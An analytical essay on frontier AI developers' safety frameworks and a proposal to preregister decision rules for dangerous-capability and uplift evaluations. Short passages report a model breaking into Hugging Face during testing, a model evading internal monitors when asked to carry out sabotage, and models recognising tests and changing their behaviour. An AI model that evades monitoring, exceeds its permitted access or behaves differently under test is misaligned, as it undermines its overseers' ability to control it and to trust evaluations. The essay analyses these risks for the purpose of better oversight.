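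*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approves of its clearer structure but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment". The sections on safeguards generally do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

### Why Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance

Anthropic's original policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the evaluations for the next level of safeguards before building models that needed the current level.

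In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. It concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge the assessments.

The practical argument is good, because a test that was hard for a 2023 model may be trivial for a 2026 model. But Anthropic could replace its tests every few months and still write down, before each run, which result would count as crossing the threshold. If an affirmative case doesn't specify that result in advance, the company decides after seeing the scores whether its own argument is convincing.

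In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

### Anthropic's changes, 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had departed from the first version. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others it considered better. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and taking the best. The policy also required tests to show that models were a sixfold increase in scale away from danger, but the tests in one domain were not designed to show this.

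Anthropic judged that these departures posed minimal risk. It said that the delay had improved the tests and that its methods did not allow confident predictions about the sixfold margin. The new policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic disclosed all this itself, whereas most of the psychologists in the study by Claesen and colleagues did not fully disclose their departures from their preregistered plans. But when a company relaxes a rule after missing it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one.

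Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is a set of protections against the theft of its models. On 14 May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard must stop. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3.

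Anthropic's reason was that a trick that defeated the safeguards was more likely than theft to let large numbers of people use an unguarded model, which was its main worry about biological and chemical weapons. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing a model. That may be right, but the analysis would have been more persuasive a year earlier, before a release depended on meeting the standard.

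Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, two weeks after its admission about Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold in question under the old policy was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The current research threshold is much higher, since a model must replace the whole research staff or help to double the rate of progress. A separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage covers some of the same risk. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks even though it judged that the model had not crossed the old threshold, so it did not use that judgement to avoid all the extra work.

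Anthropic reworded the new research threshold in April and again in July. Under the July version, progress that stays steady only because AI tools are offsetting a slowdown from other causes does not meet the threshold. Anthropic excluded this case because the trend might continue, and the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway acceleration. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

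The rewrite also withdrew a broader promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so by its account it changed the rule before having to apply it.

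Revisions can also make a policy stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the April 2026 update, reports that the company now tracks some risks at lower levels of ability and has raised its security standard for misuse.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule for Critical models for the first time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

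By then OpenAI was also dealing with a separate incident, in which another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Safeguards that depend on a capability assessment fail in the same way if the assessment is too low.

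On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some of the company's training and said its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework because upcoming models needed a broader approach. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

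It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, because the wording of its framework supports two readings. OpenAI stopped much of the work, at considerable cost, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. The company could argue that the halt applied only once it had formally rated Astra as Critical, and that it had specified suitable safeguards by then. A stricter reader could point out that the framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI merely expects to reach Critical.

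OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it does not seem to have published a new version before Astra's release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any major training run continues, and said a framework for this was still in progress. OpenAI therefore decided much of what it would require of a Critical model while it had one waiting for release.

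Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its announcement didn't give the threshold for this one. Readers therefore can't tell whether 91.5% was comfortably above the requirement or whether OpenAI would have accepted 80%.

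The framework also requires the argument for a Critical model's safeguards to be robust to the model's ability to evade monitoring, but it doesn't define how robust. OpenAI reported at release that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI noted that this evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

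Developers sometimes made choices after the first results that did not favour release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. Rather than dismiss the score, it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A rule against tests designed after the first results would have excluded some of the best evidence that the model was dangerous.

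### European and Californian rules

Some of these promises now have legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set risk-management criteria. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories are expected to define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers cover the "if" half of a decision rule fairly well, but developers choose them themselves.

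California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty could also discourage specific commitments, because a company that writes "we may consider pausing" is much harder to fine than one that promises to stop at a specific score.

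Companies also keep their legal documents separate from their own policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that uses relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. It is uncertain how far a court or regulator could enforce the thresholds in the original policies.

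### Three decision rules in 29 case studies

Companies other than the largest developers also use vague decision rules. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies have their AI systems tested, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of a tool called PRML read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and reported, in a funding appeal on Manifund, that a reader could work out the decision rule in only three and that only one gave an explicit numerical threshold.

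The developer has a commercial interest in that finding. PRML records an evaluation's criteria before the test and proves when they were fixed. The developer's company, Falsify OÜ, was seeking up to $25,000 on Manifund and discussing paid trials worth €3,000 to €7,500 each. There is also no sign that a second person checked the coding. However, anyone can repeat the count, because the case studies are public and the developer published a verdict on each.

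The count covers only what companies published, and some may have fixed criteria they kept private. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. The developer considered this the strongest objection so far because it would mean fewer companies need the tool.

The appeal also contains a small example of the problem. The developer's public test for the project originally required a host framework (software that other people use to run evaluations) to adopt PRML by 1 December 2026. In August the developer moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added other ways to pass, including a single paid contract. The developer said the new date reflected the timing of pending funding decisions. A dated correction on the page gives both the old test and the new one.

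## Whether the registered-report model would work for AI risk evaluations

A journal can run a registered report by itself, but no single organisation has the same powers over a test of an AI model. The developer controls access to the model and decides whether to release it, and outside evaluators do some of the testing. Someone would have to take on each of the journal's jobs:

| Part of a registered report | Psychology study | AI risk evaluation |
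|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 review | Reviewers and an editor | A national AI institute, with outside specialists |
| In-principle acceptance | The journal promises to publish | The developer promises to publish and to follow a decision rule |
| Changes to the plan | The editor approves them | The institute approves them |
| Stage 2 review | Reviewers compare article and plan | The institute or an auditor compares report and plan, with access to confidential records |

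### Who would review the plan

Machine-learning researchers have some experience of reviewing papers that have no results yet. After a pilot in 2020, *The pre-registration workshop* at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked researchers to submit an experimental protocol and run it only after acceptance. *Reproducibility* (2025) goes further, arguing for compulsory preregistration in AI research, though this would need the agreement of conferences, journals and reviewers. Even then, the requirement would miss the many risk evaluations that appear only in companies' own reports, which no conference reviews.

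In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose instead that national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, host a secure registry for uplift studies. Independent experts would review each study's methods before data collection began. The registry would restrict access to the plans so that auditors could read them without exposing sensitive details to the public.

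This is close to Stage 1 review. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the institutes to keep secure records of results, which would reveal any registered study that never reported them. But their proposal doesn't include a promise to publish. An institute that tests models itself would need someone else to review its plans, perhaps an institute in another country.

Reviewers would have to work much faster than they do in psychology, or start much earlier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stage 1 review of a psychology study takes about nine weeks, so reviewers would have to approve most of the plan before the model was ready. The UK institute was already writing its plans that early in 2024.

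The developer would also have to commit to a level of access at that stage. Charnock and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can only send a model questions from those who can inspect its internal workings or train it further. A plan that depends on further training can't be carried out if the developer later allows only questions.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes assumptions that reviewers could examine. One is that a model would fail a dangerous task if it failed the safe task used as a substitute. Another is that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review them. Reuel and colleagues say evaluators should also record how well they expect the model to perform and how that expectation will affect their interpretation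 of the results.

### What would replace in-principle acceptance

Unlike a journal, which can agree to publish a study whatever it finds, a developer cannot promise to release a model whatever the tests find. The developer therefore still has a reason to prefer one result over another. A registered plan can make it harder to act on that preference but does not remove it.

A developer could still promise to publish the report of every registered evaluation, or to give the full results to an institute if they were too sensitive to publish. It could also guarantee outside evaluators their fee and access to future models regardless of what they found. These commitments would give evaluators much of the protection that in-principle acceptance gives psychologists.

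The developer's second promise would be a decision rule. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, ask developers to state in their reports which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. In their invented example, a company gives its criteria to the UK and US institutes before testing. It will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include a rise of 30 percentage points in novices' success and a 40% success rate for testers trying to bypass the safeguards.

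That is much more specific than the thresholds the largest developers have published. But it does not cover what the company will do if the uplift study is too small to show whether novices gained 30 points.

### Who would check the result against the plan

Software can do some of the checking. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used a tool that refused to run the experiment if the registered plan had changed by a single byte, and recorded every departure from the plan in a file that allowed additions but not deletions. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) set out a conclusion for every possible outcome in a file and archived a hash of that file before measuring anything. Its first three tests all missed their thresholds, and each time it followed the instructions written for failure.

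These methods require few resources, but a person still has to judge whether a vague plan was followed and whether the developer had already run the test privately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that an independent party confirm that the plan was complete and predated the data, and names a registered-report process as one way to do this. It also warns that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if the results stay hidden. This is consistent with the evidence from psychology, where preregistration without a promise to publish has had little clear effect on positive results.

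### Developers usually want a negative result

A developer usually gains from finding no dangerous ability, because a worrying result can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. The freedom in running and analyzing studies that leads psychologists to confirm too many hypotheses could therefore lead developers to report too many reassuring results. A developer might stop improving its prompts too early, count a model's refusals as failures to do the task, or recruit too few people to detect a difference.

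McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries in which companies benefited from claims that their products were safe. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both companies deceived others deliberately, but psychology's experience suggests that AI developers could also mislead themselves through choices that each seemed reasonable at the time.

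If fixing plans in advance worked, alarming findings should become more common. Inconclusive findings should too, because developers could no longer present a small study with no significant difference as evidence of safety. Both could rise well above current levels. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. Six found no significant benefit, and four did not report a sample size. One had eight people per group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists another with eight participants in total.

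Such small studies would often miss real effects even if every developer were scrupulous, so these results are not evidence of bias. A later increase in alarming findings would not prove that registration worked, because models are also becoming more capable. A fair test would compare registered and unregistered evaluations of the same models.

A registered plan would also restrain evaluators who have an incentive to find dangerous capabilities. A company may want to advertise a model's hacking skills to customers who defend computer networks, and an organisation that raises money to reduce AI risks may benefit from alarming results.

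### An uplift study with a rule for every outcome

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help novices with dangerous laboratory work. It chooses a harmless procedure that biosecurity experts consider a fair substitute, and randomly assigns novices to attempt it with the internet alone or with the internet and the model. About 10% of novices succeed without the model, and the experts advise that a rise of 10 percentage points would call for stronger safeguards.

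The first draft of the plan has 20 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only for an increase. If the model doubles the success rate, an average of two people will succeed without it and four with it. The test will miss this difference about three times in four. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable in small samples, will miss it nearly nine times in ten. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the model doubles novices' success rate.

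A Stage 1 reviewer would ask for an equivalence test, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for non-significant results. Only the upper margin matters, because a model that makes novices perform worse is not a safety problem. The evaluators calculate a 90% confidence interval for the rise and check whether it lies entirely below 10 points. If the model gives no help, about 155 people per group will provide a 90% chance of showing that the rise is below 10 points.

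The plan can then specify an action for every result. The examples below assume that 16 of the 155 people without the model succeed:

| Result | Example with the model | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval below 10 points | 17 succeed (−5 to 6 points) | Rise of concern ruled out | Release with the usual safeguards |
| Interval above zero and reaching 10 points or more | 32 succeed (4 to 17 points) | The model helps, perhaps by a dangerous amount | No release until outside testers fail to get past stronger safeguards |
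| Interval includes both zero and 10 points | 24 succeed (−1 to 11 points) | Inconclusive | Same restriction, unless a larger registered study rules out the rise |
| A validity check fails | Any number | No usable result | Same restriction until a repaired study is complete |

Evaluators could check the task's validity by adding a third group with an expert coach. If even coaching doesn't raise the success rate, the task is probably too hard to show whether a model helps.

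The rule for inconclusive results matters most for the developer's incentives. If the model can be released after an inconclusive result, the easiest way to pass is to run a small study. If it must be restricted instead, a developer that wants to release it has a good reason to recruit more people, because with only 20 per group, even a useless model would pass no more than about a third of the time.

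With 155 per group, the rule would lead to these results:

| True rise | Rise of concern ruled out | Inconclusive | Rise detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 points | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 10 points | 5% | 15% | 80% |

A model that gives half the help the experts worry about, a rise of 5 points instead of 10, would pass only 38% of the time. Otherwise, the developer would have to restrict it, at least until a larger study ruled out a 10-point rise. Developers may find this unfair, but a study of this size cannot reliably distinguish a 5-point rise from no rise or a 10-point one.

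Vaccaro and colleagues would want a larger study. They argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so studies should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% with that power takes about 275 people per group. But their example of an effect worth planning for is a fivefold increase, which in this study would be a rise from 10% to 50%. About 26 people per group could detect that. The choice of the smallest effect of concern therefore affects the size of the study far more than the choice of power does, and the developer should not be the only one to make it.

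*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. That makes sense when a company claims that its product makes workers more productive. But in the uplift study, a one-sided test at that level would have about 46% power to detect a rise to 20%, down from 80%, so a dangerous model would be more likely to pass.

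### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from three companies. The participants worked on tasks that represented steps in making a virus, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory run by the research organisation Active Site. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded.

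The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 27% and 12%, also far too high. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues describe it as underpowered.

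Whether the trial was inconclusive depends on the margin. Based on a 90% confidence interval calculated from the counts, the largest plausible rise in the success rate is about 5 percentage points, so the trial would have passed the hypothetical developer's 10-point rule. But the researchers' 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled novices' chances of success. Without a margin registered in advance, a developer could cite the first interval while a critic cited the second. A better rule would state what counts as a dangerous rise at several possible base rates.

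Registering the main outcome also prevented the researchers from choosing their headline result after seeing the data. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it (p = .059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = .025). Without a registered outcome, a researcher could have headlined the second comparison to show an effect or omitted it to show none. Hong and colleagues reported both and put the main outcome first.

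The type of task can matter even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%, which exceeds a 10-point margin. A developer that could pick between a laboratory test and a computer test after seeing both results could make its model look safe, so the plan has to specify which test will count.

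### New prompts and new models

Evaluators can adapt their prompts to each model and still fix a minimum effort in advance, but it is harder to know how much effort is enough. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify that their effort is enough when the danger is a malicious user, because evaluators can have advantages that the user lacks, such as a version of the model without safeguards. For harm that a model might cause on its own, evaluators would need to come close to the limit of the model's abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have. A plan can state the assumption that they will come close enough, so that reviewers can challenge it, but the assumption could still be false.

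Another worry is that new models will make a registered plan obsolete. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) made new models part of its plan. After a pilot with 14 existing models, it registered its data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds in March 2026, along with a rule for choosing future models. It then tested six models that did not exist when the plan was registered, so the plan could not have been adjusted to fit their results.

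A threshold lasts longer if it is defined by harm instead of a test score. A benchmark can become too easy within a year, but a model that enables a fifth of novices to do dangerous laboratory work is as worrying in 2027 as it was in 2024. Evaluators could therefore replace the benchmark and keep the threshold. They would still have to review the comparison group, because the ordinary tools available to novices increasingly include older AI models.

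A reassuring result goes out of date quickly, however well evaluators plan the study. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a new analysis of the Active Site records, carried out by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt. The mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and the analysts found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

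A decision rule should therefore apply only to the models tested and specify a date or level of improvement that triggers a new study. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and repeating the human trial when the prediction crosses a threshold. This could save months, but there are still too few good uplift studies for such predictions to be reliable.

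### Secret plans and models that recognise tests

A developer that reads the test questions in advance could train its model to do badly on them. The simplest protection is to publish the decision rule and have an institute keep the questions secret. This does not work when the developer runs the test itself, as developers often do. In that case, an outside evaluator could repeat part of the evaluation with new questions.

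Some evaluations are too dangerous to publish. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of disclosure for conference papers. Authors would normally publish their materials. If that was too risky, they would show them to a confidential panel. If even the panel could not see the materials, the authors could still describe the work but could not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold.

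The same rule would suit companies' reports. A developer could still keep details secret, but would then lose the right to make a strong claim. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already protect confidential material with legal agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer show sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

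Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour. Psychologists have a similar problem with participants who guess the purpose of a study, and registering a plan has never solved that either. Evaluators can commit in advance to look for signs that a model recognised the test, and to treat a reassuring result as inconclusive if they find any. Recognition affects alarming results less, because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it.

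### Developers who ignore the rule

A journal gains very little by breaking its promise to publish, but a developer can release a valuable product months earlier by breaking its decision rule. Registration would not stop the release, though it would make the breach easier to see because the company could no longer argue about what the threshold had been.

Only a regulator or a court could do that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that regulators set uplift thresholds that trigger a mandatory review. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. Their second condition would stop developers from benefiting from weak tests. It would also be extremely hard to meet, because they believe nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions. Governments that find this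 too strict could start by enforcing developers' own registered decision rules, although developers might then register weaker ones.

### What evaluators should leave open

After a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much and that success is too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed descriptions of how people use the model and where they get stuck.

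Their pilot illustrates both sides of the argument. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. The team's observations were more useful. While designing the study, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, a problem no registered outcome would have captured.

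Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, though, and a developer still has to decide whether to release its model. A detailed description with no decision rule could support either choice. Evaluators can use a decision rule and also describe what they observe in detail, as psychologists do when they report exploratory results in a separate section of a registered report.

Uplift studies and automated tests with a known set of tasks are well suited to a fixed plan. Before they begin, evaluators can decide what to compare, which outcome to measure, how large a sample to use, how to treat refusals and what action to take for each result. They need more freedom when they look for unknown dangers, try to break safeguards or investigate why a model helped. A fixed list of attacks would miss any that the evaluators had not thought of.

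If this open search unexpectedly turns up a dangerous ability, the developer should restrict the model at once, but an unexpected sign of safety should not count until a registered test confirms it. In psychology, exploratory results need confirmation whichever way they point. The rule should differ here because missing a dangerous ability can do far more harm than delaying a release. This asymmetry would also give a developer less reason to search hard, since whatever it found could only count against its model. Outside evaluators, with guaranteed pay and access, should therefore do much of the searching.
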